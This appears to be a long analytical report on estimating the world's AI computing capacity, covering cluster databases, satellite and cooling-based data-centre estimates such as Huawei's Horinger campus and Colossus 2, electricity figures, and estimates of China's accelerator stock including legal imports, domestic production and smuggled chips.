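Two checks of the Chinese data give very different results. Based on estimates by the market research firm IDC, the list had between 10% and 20% of China's total 16-bit computing power in every year from 2020 to 2024. But according to press reports, ByteDance and Tencent alone had bought about 540,000 Hopper chips by the end of 2024, and the list has 8,000 of them, or 1.5%.

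This is partly because many Chinese entries list a cluster's performance but not its chips, so they count towards the comparison with IDC but not towards a comparison by chip or company. Chinese announcements also often leave out the numerical precision, give one total for several campuses, or report the number of server racks. The 10–20% figure depends on IDC's total, which may include machines too small or too ordinary for the list. If so, coverage of large clusters is higher.

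Chinese owners have reasons to keep their clusters secret. After several of them announced supercomputers in the late 2010s and early 2020s, the United States sanctioned the companies and centres involved, and by 2022 China had stopped submitting machines to the Top500. Owners of smuggled chips have even more reason for secrecy. The team added fewer Chinese clusters for 2021 and 2022, but the number rose again in 2024.

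The researchers also keep their method for finding Chinese clusters private, because people had removed Chinese web pages or replaced them with malware after public reports cited them. The public version of the data hides the names of Chinese clusters, removes the links and rounds each number to one significant figure. Rounding turns 14,900 chips into 10,000 and 15,100 into 20,000, an error of about a third either way. Outsiders also can't check whether a Chinese cluster they know of is already on the list.

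According to Epoch AI, 97% of the 482 records in the processed version of the data include a country, but only 59% include an owner's name or a link to a source. If most of the other 41% are Chinese, China has a much larger share of the clusters than of the computing power.

### How the Federal Reserve uses the list

De Soyres and colleagues, economists at the US Federal Reserve, used the list to chart each region's computing capacity. In the notes to their chart, they repeat the coverage estimate of 10–20% and say that readers should treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. They left China out of their chart of planned capacity because they had too little information about Chinese projects.

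Those warnings are sensible, but the American total also probably counts the first 100,000 chips of Colossus twice, because the Federal Reserve added up every reported cluster. The total rises by 100 quintillion operations per second in September 2024, which fits those first 100,000 chips, and by another 198 quintillion in February 2025, which is exactly the 16-bit speed of Colossus with all 200,000 chips. Double counting would make the American total for July 2025, 1,401 quintillion, about 8% too high.

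The Federal Reserve's total for China at the end of 2024 is 349 quintillion, while Pilz and colleagues counted 146 quintillion. Some of the difference could come from clusters that Epoch AI added later or from expansions counted twice. Double counting could in principle push a supposed lower bound above the true figure, but the Federal Reserve's total is still less than half of IDC's estimate of 725 quintillion.

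The trend is even harder to interpret than the level. Between December 2024 and July 2025, recorded capacity grew by 52% in the United States and by 3% in China. Chinese companies may have built less, or researchers may have found fewer of their new clusters. The accessible version of the data also contains an error. From January to June 2025, the Chinese values are missing and the other regions' values are shifted one column to the left. As a result, the European Union's value appears under China, whose capacity seems to fall from 349 to 59 quintillion in a month.

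### Surveys of cloud regions

Cloud companies can keep their clusters secret, but they have to tell customers where they can rent GPUs. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins of the Oxford Internet Institute used this information to make a different kind of list in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). They surveyed the cloud regions of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent in October 2023. A cloud region is a group of connected data centres that a provider offers as one location, usually named after a nearby city.

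The six companies had 187 regions in 39 countries, and customers could rent at least one of five Nvidia GPU models in 101 of them. China had 27 of these regions and the United States had 22. Ranking countries' computing power by number of regions would put China ahead, but the list of clusters puts the United States far ahead.

The difference arises because a region counts once whether it has 500 GPUs or 50,000. A country with five regions of 500 GPUs each would score five, and a country with one region of 50,000 would score one, despite having 20 times as many GPUs. If three companies each open a region near the same city, the country scores three.

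The types of GPU on offer give a better idea of what the regions can do. Only eight American regions and one in the Netherlands offered the H100, then Nvidia's newest model. Most of the Chinese regions offered the V100, a 2017 model with about an eighth of the H100's 16-bit speed. Lehdonvirta and colleagues also interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud companies, but none would or could say how many GPUs any region had. They generally agreed that American regions probably had more GPUs of a given type than regions elsewhere, so counting GPUs would widen the American lead.

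In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu extended the survey to nine providers with about 70% of the world market. They asked separately which country hosts the computing power, where the data centre's owner comes from and where the chip's seller comes from. An Amazon region in Ireland with Nvidia chips would be Irish by the first test and American by the other two.

These surveys are most useful for finding countries where people can rent accelerators locally, including some, such as Peru, that had only one region with GPUs. They are less reliable as evidence that a country has none. The 2023 survey left out TPUs, smaller cloud companies and private clusters, so a data centre full of Meta's own GPUs would not have counted.

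## What can satellite images and power data reveal?

Cloud companies can keep the number of GPUs in a building secret, but they can't easily hide the cooling equipment. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which a large data centre has to release outdoors. Epoch AI uses the cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of individual sites in its data-centre database. It says the latest version covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power.

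For each site, researchers find the buildings, identify and count the cooling units, and estimate how much heat the units can remove. From that they estimate the IT power, and then the number of chips. The power estimate is based mostly on physical evidence at the site, but the chip estimate usually also depends on an informed guess about which chips the owner bought.

### Finding the site

The search for a data centre often starts with a news report that names only a city or county. After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of Madison County for large areas of freshly cleared land. They found buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they already knew of in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres nearby.

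From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory. The researchers identify data centres by looking for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation. In China the substation is often inside its own building, but the cables are still visible.

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs. They are too coarse to show individual fans, so Epoch AI buys commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. It sometimes uses video or thermal images from drones to check whether a site is running.

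### From fans to megawatts

To estimate how much heat a cooling unit can remove, Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products. It fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type and from features visible in an image, such as the number and diameter of its fans. The model's output then goes into a simple formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

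The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies, which the same units have to remove.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Epoch AI assumes that a Google data centre's total power at peak is 1.2 times its IT power, and that the heat to be removed is between those two figures. The building's IT power would then be between 175 and 210 megawatts.

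Most sites have no permit that allows such a direct test. According to the specifications, a unit's true capacity could be half or twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. When Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same cases. Its further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80% of the time.

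Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. When the researchers treated the equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as cooling towers, they got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. The researchers caught the error because the estimate was far too high for a building of that size, but they could miss a smaller error of the same kind. Another team might also read the same image differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images.

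### Permits, grid connections and company statements

Documents can narrow the range. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. If the generators can run the whole site, their total capacity is a good guide to its peak power. But the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less backup than they would need to run the whole site. Gas turbines also need permits, and the applications may include blueprints and the planned number of buildings. Grid operators sometimes publish large new connections. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, did so in 2024.

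Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building at the Abilene campus in Texas. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. Their agreement is reassuring because some came from Epoch's own cooling and chip models and others from reported power capacity, although the highest is 37% above the lowest.

Analysts can also use satellite images to correct a company's statements. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had reached 1 gigawatt, but Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the site's operational IT power that month even lower, at 239 megawatts, because some cooling equipment was unfinished.

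By June, Epoch AI's estimate was 946 megawatts. It based this figure on the chip numbers and server power in a SpaceX securities filing and compared it with the equipment on site. The cooling units could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the power equipment about 900. Both are slightly below the estimate, but the differences are well within the usual error. The estimate has since risen to 1,246 megawatts.

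### From megawatts to chips

The conversion to chips has to allow for everything else that uses electricity in the computer halls:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Epoch AI estimates that servers in systems built around Nvidia's GB200 use 1.53 times as much power as their AI chips alone, because they also contain ordinary processors and other parts. Network switches and other IT equipment outside the servers multiply that by 1.14, bringing IT power to about 1.74 watts for each watt of chip power. Cooling and other building equipment raise the total to 2.44 watts, so the AI chips account for about 41% of the site's peak electricity use.

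The SpaceX filing describes a real installation with about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 megawatts of server power, or 1,909 watts per processor. Multiplying by the 1.14 overhead factor gives about 2,180 watts. The corresponding figure for an H100 is about 1,450 watts, as in the estimate of OpenAI's capacity. The table shows what these figures imply for a site with 100 megawatts of IT power.

| | If all the chips are H100s | If all the chips are GB200s |
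|---|---|---|
| IT power per chip | 1,450 watts | 2,180 watts |
| Number of chips | 69,000 | 46,000 |
| H100e per chip | 1 | 2.53 |
| Total H100e | 69,000 | 116,000 |

The same site would have a third fewer chips but about 1.7 times as much computing power. The filing's figures for the next version, the GB300, imply about 44,000 chips and 111,000 H100e. An analyst therefore needs to know which generation a site uses, but mixing up these two Blackwell versions would change the estimate by only about 5%.

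Even a disclosed chip count can be ambiguous. A GB200 is strictly a package containing two B200 GPUs, but Epoch AI has found that people in the industry who write "GB200 chips" usually mean the individual GPUs. The power figures for Colossus 2 support that reading, because if the filing meant packages, each GPU would have only about 955 watts of server power, which is far too little.

When nobody has disclosed the chip type, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying one quarter before the site opened. It assumes B200s for a Microsoft building that opened in the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of TPU v6e and v7 for a Google building that opened in early 2026. Small differences between buildings can also hint at the chip type. At Abilene, a later building had the same design as the earlier ones but slightly larger chillers. Epoch AI took this as a sign that the servers used more power,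 which would fit a switch to the B300.

*Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) says that for most sites, the final estimate in H100e should be within a factor of 1.5 of the true figure 80% of the time. The factor is 1.3 for sites that have held the record for computing capacity, because more information is available about them and researchers have studied them more closely. If the estimator is well calibrated, the estimates for about 20 of the 99 sites should still be off by more than these factors.

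If errors in power and chip type are independent, and power alone accounts for a factor of 1.4, the overall factor of 1.5 allows a factor of only about 1.25 for errors in chip type. That is much less than the difference between an H100 and a GB200. The overall range therefore depends on the researchers usually identifying the right generation. It is reasonable to assume they do for a company that buys large numbers of new Nvidia chips, but less so for an unknown tenant or a company that moves old chips into a new building.

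### Huawei's Horinger campus

Huawei's data-centre campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how the method works when official documents provide very little information. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated in November 2026 that the campus had 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings, but their cooling equipment differs greatly. The buildings in the North zone have few or no visible cooling towers, so they probably don't contain powerful AI chips, and Cottier and Bye left them out. Four apparently complete buildings in the South and West zones have dense rows of cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power. Huawei's documents also describe servers at the campus that are designed mainly for training and running large models. The campus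 probably has other kinds of users too, so some of the 286 megawatts may go to ordinary computing.

The researchers then had to work out which buildings were running. In one image, water vapour seems to rise from at least one cooling tower. In another, several fans have coloured ghosts around them, which indicates they were turning when the satellite took the picture. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also notes cars parked in front of one building. On this evidence, the first building was running by June 2025, the second by May 2026 and the third by August.

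The evidence for the fourth building was a local government announcement that its completion filing had gone through in September 2026. Epoch AI allowed three more months for Huawei to install the servers, so it left the building out of the November estimate.

The buildings may also be partly empty. About 76% of server racks in the surrounding district are reportedly in use, so Epoch AI multiplied its capacity estimate for each building by that share. This gives the three running buildings 170 megawatts of IT power, compared with about 224 megawatts if they were full. The district's average may not apply to Huawei's newest buildings, and the images alone can't show how full those are.

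No public document lists the chips at Horinger. Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips start running four months after they are sold. They estimated that Horinger has 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or about 81,000 H100e. As a check, they compared the result with Huawei's total sales. Horinger would have about 11% of all the 910Cs sold early enough to be running by August, which is plausible for one of China's largest AI data centres.

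The table compares Horinger with the estimate for Colossus 2 at the time.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger as a share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 megawatts | 946 megawatts | 18% |
| Number of chips | 113,000 | 440,000 | 26% |
| Computing power | 81,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e | 7% |
| H100e per megawatt | 476 | 1,175 | 41% |

Comparing the two sites by electricity alone would make Horinger's computing capacity look more than twice as large as it is, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. The 90% interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Even the top of that range is only 13% of the Colossus 2 figure, so the conclusion that Horinger is much smaller does not depend on the exact occupancy or chip mix. With the newer estimate of 1,475,000 H100e for Colossus 2, the central estimate of Horinger's capacity falls from 7% to 5.5% of Colossus 2's.

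This compares two sites, but China's total stock depends on how many others there are. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese campuses probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

### What the images miss

Companies often rent space in a building and share its cooling system with other tenants. An image may show that such a building can remove 60 megawatts of heat, but it can't show whether one tenant has filled half of it with GPUs or ten tenants run ordinary servers. A single AI project may also occupy several kinds of building. Meta's Prometheus uses weatherproof tents, rented halls and Meta's own data centres, according to beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI had to combine the images with land-use maps and gas-turbine permits to estimate Prometheus's capacity.

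Some buildings reveal little about the chips inside, even when one company uses all the space. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover this design, though its researchers expect the design to become less practical as chips use more power. Data on Amazon's sites was also a weak input to the estimate of Trainium2 chips that later proved too high. New designs in China may cause similar problems. *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus planned for up to 800 megawatts that has no central chillers.

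Empty and half-filled halls complicate estimates everywhere because operators install cooling before they install all the servers. An estimate based on fans therefore gives the number of chips a building could hold, and moving fans show only that some of the chips are running. Cottier gives a typical error of six months either way for the date a site starts operating, or three months for the record-holding sites. That error matters because, at the recent growth rate, the world's computing capacity increases by about 60% in six months.

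Images rarely show who owns the chips. In a version of the database with 96 sites, Epoch AI names a chip owner for 86 and a user for 71, and it marks some of those names as likely or speculative. Ownership is especially uncertain at some large Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a campus in Inner Mongolia run by VNET, a data-centre operator, has 123,000 H100e, more than Horinger, but says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips.

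### How much of the world's stock is at tracked sites

The tracked sites' share of the world's running AI computing power rose from 26% at the end of March 2026 to the 46% estimated for early December. Cottier calculated the March figure by dividing 5.2 million H100e at the tracked sites by the 20.2 million sold through 2025. The interval around the December estimate runs from less than a third to more than three-quarters.

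The five largest sites average about 1,100 H100e per megawatt. If the other sites had the same ratio, the 99 sites together would have about 17 million H100e, but the true number is probably lower because smaller sites often have older chips.

The missing half is also skewed towards smaller and older sites. Epoch AI mostly looks for the largest data centres and, with some exceptions, includes only those that started running in 2024 or later. That leaves out many older ones that may have received AI chips since they opened. Epoch AI also acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power.

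### National electricity figures

A country's electricity use might help to count the chips that site surveys miss. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites an estimate by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an American government research centre, that data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and would use 6.7% to 12% by 2028. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy policy, estimated that data centres worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of global electricity use.

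These figures cover all data centres, including those that run websites, bank accounts and company email. Electricity meters don't separate AI from other computing, so both organisations estimate how many servers of each type are in use, largely from shipment data, and multiply each number by the power that type needs. The AI share therefore depends on an estimate of how many AI servers companies have bought.

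A power estimate calculated from chip sales is a poor check on the number of chips. Epoch AI, for example, calculates the power capacity of the world's AI data centres from chip sales and the chips' maximum rated power. In January 2026 its sales data implied that 15 million H100e needed more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). That is about 670 watts per H100e, and dividing the 10 gigawatts by that figure only gives 15 million again. If the sales estimate were 30% too high, the power estimate would be too, and the two would still agree.

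The connection can be hard to see when a power organisation publishes the number. Modern Power Systems reports an estimate from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, of about 5 gigawatts of AI power capacity in the United States. Epoch AI co-wrote the report, so it would be risky to treat the figure as independent evidence from the electricity industry. The same problem can affect figures for individual sites. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that the power figures in its older list of clusters come from multiplying the number of chips by their rated power and by standard overheads, so they can't be used to test the chip counts.

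Figures for total electricity use depend less on chip sales data, but they set only a loose upper limit on the number of chips. American data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, an average of 20 gigawatts. If all the roughly 3.2 million AI chips sold worldwide in 2022 and 2023 had been in the United States, and each had used as much power as an H100, they would have needed about 6.5 gigawatts, including cooling. The true number of chips could have been twice as high without their power use exceeding the national total.

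Subtracting ordinary computing from the total does not help much either, because the total is uncertain. Uptime Institute (2026) notes that Lawrence Berkeley's upper estimate for 2025 is about 50% above its lower one, and that operators disclose too little for accurate models. Suppose a country's data centres use between 200 and 300 terawatt-hours a year, and ordinary computing accounts for 150. AI would then use between 50 and 150, a threefold range, even if the figure for ordinary computing were right.

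Counting buildings avoids some of these problems. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes a commercial model from SemiAnalysis that tracks more than 5,000 data centres outside China and more than 1,000 in China. It puts total capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026 and more than 24 gigawatts in China, where published estimates had differed by a factor of 15. These totals include ordinary data centres, so using them to estimate the number of AI chips requires knowing what is inside each building.

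## How many accelerators are in China?

Estimates for China differ more than those for any other country with a large stock of AI chips. A reasonable central figure for the end of 2025 is about 2 million H100e, a tenth of the world total, but the true number could be as low as 1.5 million or as high as 3 million. Foreign companies sell China some of its accelerators legally, Chinese companies make others, and smugglers bring in chips that American export controls ban. The evidence is good for legal sales, fair for domestic production and poor for smuggling.

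The first two rows of the table come from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which the newsletter ChinaTalk tries to add up every source of Chinese computing power. The figure for smuggled chips comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

| Source of the chips | H100e at the end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
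| Smuggling | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Total | About 2 million | About 1.5–3 million, if the three errors are independent |

Epoch AI's ownership data give Chinese companies a much lower share, just over 5% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI notes that these data leave out smuggled chips. Adding 660,000 H100e for them raises the share to about 8.5%, and including chips from the smaller Chinese designers brings it above 9%, close to the 10% that Epoch AI estimates from customs records.

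An official Chinese figure is somewhat lower. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second. If the figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals the computing power of about 1.6 million H100s.

### Legal imports

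Chinese companies have legally bought about 2 million foreign accelerators, according to ChinaTalk, which relies mostly on Epoch AI's sales data. Together these chips have less than a quarter of the computing power of 2 million H100s, because Nvidia kept designing weaker models to comply with American rules.

| Chip | Main period of sale in China | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020–22 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
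| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |
| AMD models | Various | 35,500 | 22,000 |

The A100 figure is the least certain, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and analysts have to guess how many went to China. Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 specifically for Chinese buyers, so the numbers of those chips in China are easier to estimate.

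The H20 accounts for three-quarters of these chips and about half of their computing power. Its rated speed is about 15% of an H100's, but it can move data in and out of memory quickly, which matters more for running a finished model than for training one. ChinaTalk argues that an H20 may be better than an H100 for running models. If so, measuring China's legal imports in H100e understates how useful they are.

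Legal sales of the more powerful H200 have added little so far. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the United States allowed their sale in December 2025. If Beijing released the roughly 600,000 reportedly stored in Hong Kong, China's legal imports would more than double.

### Huawei's output

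Published estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 to 805,000 Ascend chips. The main models were the 910B and the newer 910C, which has more than twice the 910B's rated speed. The table converts each estimate at 0.34 H100e for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C, in line with Epoch AI's figures.

| Estimate | 910B | 910C | Total | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Not split | Not split | 200,000 | 68,000–154,000 |
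| Bernstein, an investment research firm | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 555,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips that Huawei made entirely with Chinese parts. This would exclude a large part of Huawei's production. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) reports that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. China had also acquired 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, mostly from Samsung, which was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

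A 910C contains two logic dies and a 910B contains one, so the chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025 would have required about 1.46 million dies. Huawei could have made those chips from its stockpile of Taiwanese dies alone, even after using some of it in 2024.

Huawei's revenue also points to the higher estimates. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) puts its revenue from AI processors at $7.5 billion in 2025. That works out to about $9,300 per chip for 805,000 chips but $37,500 for 200,000, which is roughly what Nvidia charges for a Blackwell chip with more than three times a 910C's rated speed.

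Bernstein's and SemiAnalysis's estimates differ by only 15% in the number of chips but by more than 40% in computing power, because SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei had largely switched to the 910C. Epoch AI favors SemiAnalysis's estimate because SemiAnalysis's work is more detailed, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

These differences matter much more for China's total than for a comparison with the United States. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, it would have produced only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia. The paper treats 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption and calls it double the highest public estimate, which is wrong because SemiAnalysis's estimate is slightly higher than 800,000.

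Huawei's output has grown since then. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, or 880,000 H100e. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis had expected production to fall in 2026 as Huawei ran out of foreign memory. Epoch AI thinks Huawei avoided part of that shortage by designing a new model, the 950PR, which probably uses a more common type of memory. The 950PR would make up half of the 1.5 million, and another 430,000 would be 910Cs, which would use up the remaining foreign memory.

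### Cambricon and smaller designers

The evidence is better for Cambricon than for Huawei because Cambricon is a listed company and publishes its unit sales. It sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. To estimate how many were data-centre accelerators, Epoch AI subtracted the small chips that Cambricon sells for use in other devices. The small chips brought in 3.39 million yuan in 2025, which implies sales of about 7,200 at the 2024 average of 471 yuan each. That leaves about 110,000 accelerators.

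The same report implies that Cambricon sold about 25,000 accelerators in 2024. Independent reporting suggests that ByteDance bought around 20,000 of them, which fits Cambricon's statement that its largest customer accounted for 79% of its revenue. The two years' sales come to only about 35,000 H100e, or 5% of Huawei's output in the same period, because Cambricon's main chip has about a quarter of an H100's rated speed. Cambricon will matter more if it meets its target of making 500,000 chips in 2026.

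China also has at least eight smaller accelerator designers. ChinaTalk estimates that Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has sold 470,000 chips, Baidu's Kunlunxin 200,000 and Hygon 160,000. Together with Cambricon, these companies have sold almost as many accelerators as Huawei, but with less than a third of the computing power. Epoch AI's world total includes Cambricon but leaves out the others, which lowers the total by about 160,000 H100e.

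### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips

A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain, which Epoch AI calls diversion, and then reach a buyer in China, which it calls resale. Epoch AI estimates the total number of smuggled chips separately from evidence of each stage and averages the results, because adding the evidence together would count many chips twice.

The diversion estimate starts from court cases and press reports:

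smuggled chips = alleged diversions × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The allegations through 2025 cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of this computing power. In the larger one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. They explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million of these servers reached China, but other passages suggest they believe at least half did. Depending on how much reached China, the case involves between 29,000 and 141,000 H100e. Grunewald points out that the Bangkok company reported to have received the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts to run them, while all of Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred.

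The other large case is Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them in an audit in late 2025. Epoch AI lists the other 50,000 as alleged diversions worth 111,000 H100e, but says it's possible that none of them went to China.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that journalists and investigators have detected about a quarter of all diversion, based partly on loose analogies to tax evasion, with a detection rate of 25%, and corporate fraud, at 33%. It estimates total diversion at 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. This implies that roughly 130,000 H100e of the detected chips reached China, less than half of the amount alleged. With the same 130,000, the total would be 1.3 million if the detection rate were 10% and about 220,000 if it were 60%. Epoch AI gives the upper end of its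 detection range as 80% in the main text and 60% in a note.

The resale estimate is based on reporters' investigations of the Chinese market:

smuggled chips = number of vendors × chips sold per vendor ÷ share of chips sold through vendors

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. At roughly the geometric mean of each range, 75 vendors would sell 1,560 chips each, or about 118,000 together. Epoch AI estimates that about 82% of smuggled chips go through such vendors, which would bring total smuggled chips to about 144,000. Sales per vendor are the most uncertain input, since the top of the range is almost 60 times the bottom. For 2024 and 2025 together, this method gives 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

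Epoch AI gives the diversion estimate more weight because court documents contain specific quantities. The combined median, 660,000 H100e, is still closer to the resale figure because averaging random draws from two lopsided distributions pushes the median up. Averaging also raises the bottom of the interval to 290,000, above the bottom of either estimate's own interval. This narrowing would be justified if the errors in the two estimates were independent. But some cases appear in both sets of evidence and both methods rely on press investigations, so the combined interval is probably too narrow.

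### How the smuggling estimates compare

Grunewald and Tim Fist made an earlier estimate, covering only 2024, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank in Washington. The table matches the estimates by period, using Epoch AI's conversions for the first six rows.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e, with 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
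| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |
| SemiAnalysis | Until late 2026, apparently | 0.7–1.0 million | 1.0–1.7 million |

Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025 together is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips and 47% higher in computing power. The gap is larger in computing power because Epoch AI thinks about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based its resale model on CNAS's, so the agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e because of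 news of the Supermicro case alone.

C4ADS (2026) reports much smaller numbers because it counts only documented cases. It found 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. At the universities' average price of $30,000 per chip, those shipments would have contained about 440 chips. The combined total is about 0.1% of Epoch AI's 466,000.

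*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to SemiAnalysis's data, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, not counting the models Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. At 1,450 watts per H100 or 2,180 per GB200, 1.5 gigawatts could run 1 million H100s or 690,000 GB200s, equal to 1.0–1.7 million H100e. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling, the range falls to about 0.7–1.2 million H100e.

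Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted the same power figure into as many as 1.5 million GPUs. That estimate allows only 1,000 watts per chip, which is too little for an H100 plus its share of the rest of the server.

SemiAnalysis's figure is closer to Epoch AI's than it looks, because Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025. If smuggling had continued at the pace Epoch AI estimated for 2025, the total would have reached about 1.1 million H100e by mid-November 2026.

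### What the trade gaps can support

China's server records for 2024–25 total $3.8 billion and Malaysia's total $0.6 billion, a gap that Juniewicz considers consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. If a server with eight H100s costs $300,000, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 85,000 chips. If the servers each held eight Blackwells and cost $400,000, it would be 64,000 chips, or about 160,000 H100e. The gap could therefore account for between an eighth and a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

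Resale through Hong Kong, differences in classification and ordinary servers could explain part of the gap. But the discrepancies are large to explain that way, and buyers in China have a strong reason to obtain the product.

Seizures are tiny by comparison. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes one shipment bound for an unnamed Asian country. It would take more than 260 shipments of that size to fill the gap.

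SemiAnalysis relies instead on a comparison of Chinese and Taiwanese trade records. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China. They acknowledge that China records goods by origin and Taiwan by destination, so a Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia appears only in China's figures for this trade.

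The ratio of 75 is also a poor measure of the trade's size. If China recorded $7.5 billion and Taiwan $100 million, the ratio would be 75. If Taiwan recorded $50 million instead, the ratio would double, but the gap would grow only from $7.4 billion to $7.45 billion.

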